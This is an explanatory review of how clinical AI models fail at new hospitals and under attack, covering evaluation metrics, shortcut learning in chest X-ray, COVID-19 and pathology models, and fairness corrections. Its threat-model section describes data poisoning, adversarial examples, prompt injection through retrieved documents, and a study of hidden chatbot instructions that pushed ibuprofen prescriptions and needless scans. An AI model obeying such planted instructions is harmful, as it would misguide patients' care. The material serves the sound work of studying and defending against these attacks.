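# Clinical AI in new populations and care settings, and under adversarial manipulation

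## How a clinical model is tested, moved and attacked

A clinical AI model is a program that takes in data about a patient, such as blood results, a scan or a typed question, and returns a risk score, a diagnosis or advice. Many are already in use. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples: QRISK, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease; PREDICT, which estimates survival with breast cancer; and ARDA, which checks images of the retina for diabetic damage. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to generate text, now also draft clinical notes and answer patients' questions.

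A model that did well in development can fail later for two reasons. The patients, machines and working habits at a new hospital may differ from those where the training data was collected, or somebody may tamper with the model or its input data to get a particular result. Researchers use different tests and mathematics for these two problems, but a hospital that buys a model has to worry about both.

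### From past cases to an alert

Developers train a clinical model on records of past patients whose outcomes they know. To predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they pair each patient's inputs (heart rate, temperature, laboratory results) with a label recording whether the patient developed sepsis. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the labels as closely as possible, as measured by a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each error.

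A formula with enough adjustable numbers can also fit chance patterns that won't hold in new patients. Developers therefore hold back some records and test the finished model on them. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this internal validation, because the training and test patients come from the same population. This step is easy to get wrong. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, recall that the team behind CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, at first split its data by image and not by patient, so information about one person could leak from the training set into the test set.

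The model usually outputs a probability, but staff need to know whether to act, so someone has to choose an alert threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this choice should be made on medical grounds, because any threshold implies how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. If surgeons perform advanced surgery whenever an ovarian tumour has at least a 10% chance of being malignant, they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a patient with cancer. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for this decision that ranged from 5% to 40%.

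When another hospital installs the model, its parameters stay the same but the setting changes. The usual check at this stage is external validation, a test on patients from a place that supplied none of the training data. Local validation is a narrower test that uses patients from the hospital that plans to use the model.

### What the scores measure

The threshold of 10% comes from ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 people. Van Calster and colleagues examined its results on 894 women from a later study, 434 of whom had cancer. The model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer.

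Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a model flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients (here, women with a benign tumour) it leaves unflagged, 296 of 460, or 64%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 414 of 578, or 72%. When an alert goes off, nobody yet knows the diagnosis, which sensitivity and specificity take as given. A clinician can use PPV at that moment because it is calculated only from flagged patients.

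All of these measures depend on the chosen threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

ADNEX did worse on calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but the women had 434, or 23% more. A good AUROC cannot rule out this underestimation because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

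Researchers disagree about how far to trust the AUROC when a disease is rare. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), a systematic review, warns that it can overstate a model's practical usefulness because it does not reflect how many false alarms a chosen threshold will produce. Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that it is misleading, since it is meant to measure only how well a model ranks patients by risk. But they also hold that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful, so both sides want to see how the model performs at the chosen threshold.

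For example, two hospitals might each use a test with 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity on 10,000 patients.

| | Hospital where 7% have the disease | Hospital where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 700 | 200 |
| Sick and flagged (60%) | 420 | 120 |
| Healthy patients | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| Healthy but flagged (6%) | 558 | 588 |
| All flagged | 978 | 708 |
| PPV | 43% | 17% |

Staff at one hospital answer a little over two alerts for each real case. At the other they answer nearly six. The model has not changed, and neither have its sensitivity and specificity. With $p$ for the share of patients who have the disease, the general rule is:

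$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

### When the new site differs

The two hospitals in the table are a simple case of distribution shift. Write $X$ for a patient's inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ records how often each combination of inputs and outcome turns up. Distribution shift, in the definition that *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) uses, means that this joint distribution differs between the training data and the data the model later meets:

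$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{new}}(X,Y)$$

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into parts, and each part can change:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

A clinical model's inputs can change in different ways. A new scanner produces different pixels from the same tumour, which changes $P(X\mid Y)$. An older group of patients changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y\mid X)$, the risk for a patient with given inputs, and this is called covariate shift. The distinction matters when repairing a model. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators first try reweighting, a standard statistical correction for a changed mix of patients, but it barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitors. The remedy is to put the readings on a common scale.

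Input shifts are common and often large. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compared three collections of intensive-care records in pairs, using 48 measurements that vary during a stay. In each pair, between 37% and 60% of the measurements differed strongly.

**Changed prevalence.** Here $P(Y)$ differs, but $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same because the disease looks the same in those who have it. The table shows this kind of shift, and arithmetic can correct much of it. At 7% prevalence, a flagged patient's odds of disease are 420 to 558, or 0.75. At the hospital with 2% prevalence, the odds among all patients are 2 to 98 instead of 7 to 93, or 0.27 times as high. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.27 gives a flagged patient there odds of 0.20, or a probability of 17%. The correction fails if the sick patients differ too. Butler and colleagues point out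 that patients in general practice tend to be earlier in the course of a disease than hospital patients, so moving a model from a hospital to general practice may bring milder cases as well as fewer of them.

**A changed link between inputs and outcome.** $P(Y\mid X)$ can differ between hospitals, so that two patients with identical records face different risks. Differences in treatment can cause this. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model of deaths from pneumonia. In its training data, patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors were more likely to admit them to intensive care at once, so the model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. At a hospital that sent such patients home, they would survive less often than others. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) also names different standards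 of care between centres as a cause of this shift.

Changes in definitions can also alter the link between patient data and diagnosis. When specialists replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, they swapped signs of inflammation for signs of organ failure, so a different set of patients counted as having sepsis. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that hazy patches on chest X-rays that radiologists would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia might be labelled COVID-19 after 2020. Reweighting old data can't fix this, because the old labels follow definitions that doctors no longer use.

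Moving a clinical model usually produces several of these changes at once, which Butler and colleagues consider the norm in healthcare. Lasko and colleagues trace this to hospital data, which record what staff chose to measure, and when, as well as the patient's state. Doctors often order a test because they already suspect something, so even the presence of a result reflects their thinking. A powerful model will use that information, along with shortcuts such as traces of a particular X-ray machine, and become unreliable where clinical habits differ. The field has had this problem since its beginning. Homer Warner's 1961 probabilistic model of symptoms and disease failed on data from elsewhere.

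*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on external data. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more of AUROC, a large drop on a scale that runs from 0.5 to 1. Such a drop does not identify the cause, and in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) object that a single external score mixes faults in the model with differences between patients. They split Dutch heart-valve patients by how closely each resembled the development data. In several settings, the overall score was poor even though the model did as well as expected on some groups. They also found that an acceptable overall score could hide poor performance in one group.

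### Average error and worst error

All of this concerns averages. A hospital that wants to know whether a model generalises is asking for its mean error over the patients who will actually come through the door:

$$R_{\text{new}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{new}}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss on one patient, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over patients from the new site. An attacker does not draw cases at random. For that situation Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give the standard expression for adversarial risk:

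$$R_{\text{adv}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The set $\Delta$ contains every change the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by a tiny amount, and $\sup$ gives the largest loss any of those changes can cause. Because the $\sup$ is inside the average, the attacker can choose the worst change for each patient separately.

A model can score far higher on unaltered images than on attacked ones. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained models on five sets of small medical images. On unaltered tissue slides, an ordinary model scored 88.6%. When an attack program could shift each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, no ordinary model scored above 0.04% on any of the five sets. Models trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, scored between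 57% and 74% under attack, but the score on unaltered tissue slides fell to 76.1%.

Adversarial training also helped against some ordinary image faults. With blur, noise and similar faults added to the tissue slides, it raised the score from 24.9% to 45.8%, and four of the five image sets showed a gain. So models may be fragile under both attack and distribution shift partly because they rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that small changes destroy. However, Mouton and colleagues tested artificial faults in images of 32 by 32 pixels, and results could differ for scans from a second hospital.

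Robey and colleagues propose a middle ground between average-case and worst-case robustness. Their models withstand all but a small fraction of the possible changes, and lose less accuracy than models built to withstand every change. That is a sensible aim when changes happen by chance, but a determined attacker would look for the remaining fraction. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) examines the worst conditions a model could plausibly face in a hospital, without considering attackers. Using data from 10,000 patients, it estimates how badly two sepsis models could perform if doctors changed how they order tests.

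A hospital can estimate a model's average error from a decent sample of its own patients. Finding the worst-case error requires searching for the change that causes it, and a search may find nothing because it was too weak. Researchers who test attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. This rate applies only to the attacks they tried.

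### Who attacks, and where

Choosing the set $\Delta$ requires a judgement about what an attacker could plausibly do. A threat model is a written statement of that judgement, covering what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers' knowledge into three grades. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can at most send it queries and see the answers, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere between. NIST also lists attackers' goals, which are to block access to the system, make it give wrong outputs, extract private information and, with generative models, get round the owner's restrictions.

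*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) examines a hospital system built on a language model. It considers attackers who want to interfere in a patient's treatment, leak health records or cut off access. For each goal, it includes an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that could lead to it. Many of these steps are conventional hacking.

An attacker can reach a clinical model at three main points:

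- **The training data.** Data poisoning plants false or malicious material in what the model learns from. In the formula above it alters $h$ itself, so the damage can reach patients whose own records nobody has touched.
- **The input.** An attacker alters one scan or one message. An image changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong is an adversarial example, and an attacker can compute one with or without a copy of the model. With a chatbot, the attacker simply types.
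- **The documents a model reads.** In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model looks up documents and answers from them. Whoever can edit those documents can plant false facts, or instructions for the model to follow.

Planted instructions work because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST explains. A sentence in a retrieved web page can therefore act as a command. This is called prompt injection, whether the instructions are in a document or in the user's own message.

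Someone who attacks a clinical model may well be an employee. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider attackers such as radiology technicians and records staff, who add data as part of their job but cannot access the model's code or the computers that train it. The possible motives include sabotaging an institution, harming a particular group of patients, gaining an advantage over a rival and personal gain. Their scenarios are hypothetical. They also warn that the damage could be mistaken for ordinary bias or distribution shift, in which case nobody would look for an attacker.

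Fraud is the best-documented motive for attacking a clinical model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some American providers already "upcode", which means choosing the diagnosis codes that pay best, and insurers ask for test results as proof. If insurers came to rely on an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis from a scan, either the provider or the insurer would gain from altering the scan. A drug company would have a similar incentive to alter data if an algorithm judged whether patients in its trial had improved. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still lists false insurance claims among the incentives. A patient who wants opioids also has a reason to mislead a chatbot that handles prescriptions.

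Someone could manipulate a medical chatbot for commercial gain by making it favour a product. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) simulated a third party who sets up a medical chatbot and writes instructions hidden from its users. The attacks aimed to make the chatbot prescribe ibuprofen more often and order needless scans.

Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. Practice Fusion, a Californian company that sold electronic health records, admitted asking an opioid maker for nearly a million dollars to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug maker's marketing department financed the payment and helped design the alert, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2020 announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The settlement also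 covered thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies, which remain allegations. A threat model that lists only hackers and dishonest hospital staff would have missed the scheme, because the vendor itself corrupted the alerts.

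## Image models that recognise the hospital: chest X-rays and tissue slides

By 2018, neural networks that read chest X-rays had attracted a lot of interest, but it was unclear whether they worked outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first study of this question in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

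Researchers rebuilt CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, to detect pneumonia. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one copy of the model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives each copy's AUROC on images not used to train it.

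| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did clearly worse on the other hospital's images. Their lower scores on the Indiana images could be due to chance, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

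Pooling the two hospitals' data hardly improved the network's ranking of patients within either hospital. It scored 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. Its higher score of 0.931 in the bottom row came mostly from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. That ranking was usually right, since 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did.

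With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the combined test and 77% of those in Indiana.

### Why the hospital is a useful clue

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The hospital can be a shortcut if a network can identify where an image came from and if using that information reduces its training error.

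Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of each image, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which often differs between hospitals. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Small differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images may leave these traces.

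Bayes' rule shows why the source is worth knowing. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, a patient's odds of having it are:

$$\text{odds of pneumonia}=\frac{P(\text{lungs}\mid\text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{lungs}\mid\text{no pneumonia})}\times\frac{P(\text{pneumonia}\mid\text{hospital})}{P(\text{no pneumonia}\mid\text{hospital})}$$

The first factor is the evidence in the lungs. The second depends only on how common pneumonia is at the hospital, and was 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, a 43-fold difference. Training penalises wrong probabilities, so it pushes the network to include the hospital factor. This adjustment is correct for patients at those two hospitals, so testing on their images won't expose it. But the network could not have learned the right factor for a third hospital.

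The hospital factor alone can produce a high AUROC. Zech and colleagues tried scoring every image by its hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the picture completely, and got 0.861 on the combined test. To see where this comes from, let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other images that come from NIH. Pick one image at random from each group. The hospital ranks the pair correctly with probability $ab$, and if both images come from the same hospital they tie, which counts as half:

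$$\text{AUROC}=ab+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\big]=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

In the combined test $a$ was about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.80, which gives 0.86.

None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the clue, so the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients to check, with half of each set from each hospital. Overall, 5% of each set had pneumonia, but the rates at the two hospitals varied. The second column of the table below is calculated from the formula above.

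| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network's AUROC, same two hospitals | Network's AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the original hospitals and fell in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital an image came from to make its predictions, although the size of the fall is uncertain because Indiana had few cases. For the set with rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, the 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score was 0.55 to 0.73.

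The fall in AUROC on the Indiana images is a bit surprising, because applying the same wrong hospital factor to every image would have left their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Either the factor varied from image to image, or the network had learned less about lungs because an easier clue was available.

Balancing the training data in this way is the simplest remedy for a shortcut. It lowers the score a developer can report, here from 0.899 to 0.739, but the higher-scoring model did no better in Indiana. Balancing can still be difficult, because developers have to know which clue to balance and need enough sick and healthy patients from every source.

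Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove every shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

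Differences in labelling also contributed to the difference in pneumonia rates. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the other hospitals' labels followed. A network that learned the difference between hospitals was therefore partly learning how each hospital's reports were labelled.

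A model that relies on a shortcut could sometimes pass a test even at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many NIH images labelled as collapsed lung show the tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, do well wherever doctors use tubes, and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### What the COVID-19 detectors looked at

In Zech's data, each hospital had contributed images both with and without pneumonia. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors on data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

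DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what they would learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their positive images were 408 X-rays that others had collected from scientific papers' figures and from websites, and their negatives were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. The networks did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

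The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. These networks also did well on data from the same source and badly on data from elsewhere. The positive images came from several hospitals and the negative images from one, and the two sets covered different periods.

Simpler models had the same problem, which suggests that the poor results were not due to large networks being unusually prone to picking up shortcuts. Differences in what the labels meant don't seem to explain the results either. A patient can test positive for COVID-19 and still have a normal X-ray, but the drop in performance remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

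Saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction, gave a first indication of which features the networks used. The maps highlighted some areas in the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not which features in those parts matter. So the researchers also trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negative X-rays as convincing positives, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, so the X-rays did contain genuine signs of COVID-19 that a detector could learn. But it also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The detectors usually assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class.

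The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. The researchers swapped only the left-right markers between a COVID-negative X-ray and a COVID-positive one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a far larger effect than chance would explain. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the upper corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

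DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance was lost in Spain, and they suspected that part of the remaining half came from shortcuts that both datasets shared. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex as well at new hospitals as at the original one. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both places, a detector could gain from this without using any signs of disease in the lungs. Good results in external validation are therefore weaker evidence that a network detects disease than they seem.

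Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. In 2023 *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one particular shortcut. It found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, had supplied the Spanish positives that DeGrave and colleagues used. The two studies' results are compatible, because DeGrave and colleagues paired those images with negatives from a separate collection, and because a network that detects only sharpness would miss a marker in the corner of an image.

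### Race, age and sex as shortcuts

Networks can also recognise things about the patient that radiologists cannot see on an X-ray, including self-reported race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether disease detectors use this information and whether developers can prevent this.

The researchers first measured how much information about race, age and sex a disease detector encodes. They trained networks to detect disease, then froze them. Just before its final step, each network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict race, age or sex from these features alone. They used this second model's AUROC to measure the encoding, and it was high for all three attributes.

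Yang and colleagues point out that a network may encode race without using it in a diagnosis. They therefore trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and compared this encoding with the models' fairness gaps. For most tasks, the gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. When the task was to identify normal X-rays, it was the difference in how often the model called a sick patient healthy.

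The gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points, and models that encoded more demographic information had larger gaps. For the task of declaring an X-ray normal, the correlation between how strongly models encoded age and the size of their age gap was 0.82. This is consistent with the models using age as a shortcut, although a correlation can't prove it. The gaps also varied by type of image. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives an age gap of 43 points for diabetic eye disease and gaps below 2 points for skin images.

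Yang and colleagues tried several corrections during training. ReSample balances the groups by drawing more often from small ones. GroupDRO concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. Domain-adversarial training, or DANN, adds an opponent that tries to guess the patient's group from the features:

$$\min_{f,\,c}\ \max_{d}\ \big[L_{\text{disease}}(c,f)-\lambda L_{\text{group}}(d,f)\big]$$

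Here $f$ computes the features, from which $c$ predicts the disease and $d$ predicts the group. Training favours features that make $c$ accurate and $d$ inaccurate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second aim.

The corrections worked at the original hospital. Ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap with little change in AUROC, and ReSample narrowed the gaps in some settings.

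In classifying X-rays as normal, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If a disease is much more common in old people, accurate probabilities will put more of them above the alert threshold, and the model's error rates will differ between old and young people. Making the error rates equal usually means making the probabilities less accurate for at least one group.

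The researchers then tested the Boston models on five other collections of X-rays, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a good AUROC in Boston tended to have a good one elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. In five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new sites. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly correlated with fairness elsewhere.

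To see why, suppose a model makes errors at nearly the same rate for women and men. At a new hospital, its gap is:

$$\text{new gap}=\text{old gap}+\text{rise in women's error rate}-\text{rise in men's error rate}$$

A correction at the original hospital shrinks only the old gap. The other two terms depend on how the new hospital's images and patients differ, and the original data contain little information about that. In one test, a model from California had almost no gap between the sexes. On the Boston images, its rate of calling sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points.

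A developer who can't get data from the new hospital can still choose between models. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing across 42 combinations of hospital data, disease and demographic attribute. On average, picking the model whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics gave smaller gaps at new sites than picking the one with the smallest original gap. Among the training methods, DANN did best.

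But removing demographic information is not always right. Sex, for instance, affects breast cancer risk, so a model should take it into account. DANN also fails when the clue and the disease coincide completely. In the COVID-19 data, all positives came from one source, so removing information about the source from the features would also have removed information about the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out methods of this type for that reason.

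### Does more training data cure the problem?

The X-ray networks learned from at most a few hundred thousand images. A much larger and more varied collection might teach a network to ignore the quirks of individual hospitals. Pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, is a good place to test this because its models now learn from up to millions of slides, and the largest have about a billion parameters.

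Laboratories differ slightly in how they cut tissue into thin slices, stain it and scan it. A pathology foundation model learns from these scans without diagnostic labels. It turns each small patch of a slide into an embedding, a list of numbers like the features of the X-ray networks. Developers then train small models on the embeddings for particular tasks, such as finding tumours, so a flaw in the foundation model can affect all of those tasks.

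Scale alone may not help. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that label-free training is designed to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. Nothing in the training distinguishes meaningful changes, such as those in cell shape, from irrelevant ones, such as those in dye.

The robustness index measures which of the two wins. It comes from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, who took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many of these neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. The index is the ratio of the totals:

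$$\text{robustness index}=\frac{T_1+T_2+\dots+T_{2000}}{M_1+M_2+\dots+M_{2000}}$$

For patch $i$, $T_i$ is the number of its 50 neighbours that share its cancer type, and $M_i$ is the number that share its medical centre. A ratio of same-type to same-centre neighbours above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does.

Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1 on the index, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. New versions did not always score higher, as Phikon-v2 was meant to improve on Phikon but scored lower. Even 1.2 is not very impressive, because a model that placed this mix of patches at random would score 1, since a random neighbour is as likely to share a patch's cancer type as its centre. The index therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of accuracy.

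A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings correctly identified the medical centre for 99.3% of patches, but the cancer type for only 83%.

De Jong and colleagues also traced the resulting errors. Their test classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. The comparison used two cancer types with images from all five centres, so a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch if the centre made no difference. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre, so the classifier was mistaking one cancer for another because the slides shared a centre.

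Kömen and colleagues extended this work into PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 types of tissue or disease from 34 medical centres. They tested 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. Their index uses a different scale, where 1 means full robustness, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Scores in the PathoROB preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer.

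BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. It also describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. Zech and colleagues found the same shortcut in models that read chest X-rays.

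Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). The best results came from large models trained on varied data and from models that also learned from text reports. Text reports may help because they describe the tissue and rarely the scanner. But a correlation across 20 models can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effects of its variety or the training method, and even the best model was not fully robust.

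*Atlas 2* (2026) is a larger attempt, using 5.5 million slides from three institutions in Germany and the United States. BIFOLD says the model has state-of-the-art robustness on the PathoROB benchmark. Aignostics, which developed the model, also employs some of the benchmark's authors, so results from an unconnected group would be useful.

Model rankings do not seem to depend much on the choice of test. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used another measure on 20 models and three benchmarks, and the rankings agreed closely (correlation about 0.90). A hospital choosing between models can probably learn something from a public benchmark even if the benchmark does not include the hospital's own laboratory.

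### Repairing a model that is too large to retrain

Most older remedies assume that developers can train the whole network. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* points out that this is no longer realistic for most hospitals. Training the foundation model UNI, for example, took more than 100,000 slides and 32 graphics processors. Researchers have therefore looked for remedies that change little or none of the foundation model.

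One option is stain normalisation, which recolours each slide to match a reference before the model receives it. This cannot undo differences in how laboratories cut or preserved the tissue. Another option is batch correction, which shifts the embeddings so that slides from different centres overlap. It needs a reasonable mix of cases from each centre. If one hospital sends mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, forcing their embeddings to overlap can remove part of the difference between tumour and healthy tissue.

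Kömen and colleagues found that the two methods considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors without retraining the foundation model. Even when combined, the methods did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

Developers can also correct the small model that makes the diagnosis. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, from February 2026, added a penalty for sensitivity to technical differences when training these small models. The experiments used 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients and eight foundation models. Robustness improved substantially and so did accuracy, which suggests that technical clues had been interfering with the use of biological ones. Unlike the fairness corrections for chest X-rays, this method had no obvious trade-off, though developers have to apply it again for each new task.

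*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours with varied stains and scanners. Several foundation models, including Virchow, held up well, particularly when the training data for the task included a small number of slides with different staining. Adding a few such slides is easy and may sometimes be enough, but the experiment varied only colour and scanning, and a new hospital may differ in many other ways.

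Researchers can also fine-tune the foundation model, which takes far fewer resources than training it from scratch. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with heavily altered images and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the features. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported that every model tested improved on PathoROB. The robustness index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the weakest models gained the most. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching images together and pushes others apart, so a model can learn that a change of stain or scanner leaves the tissue the same.

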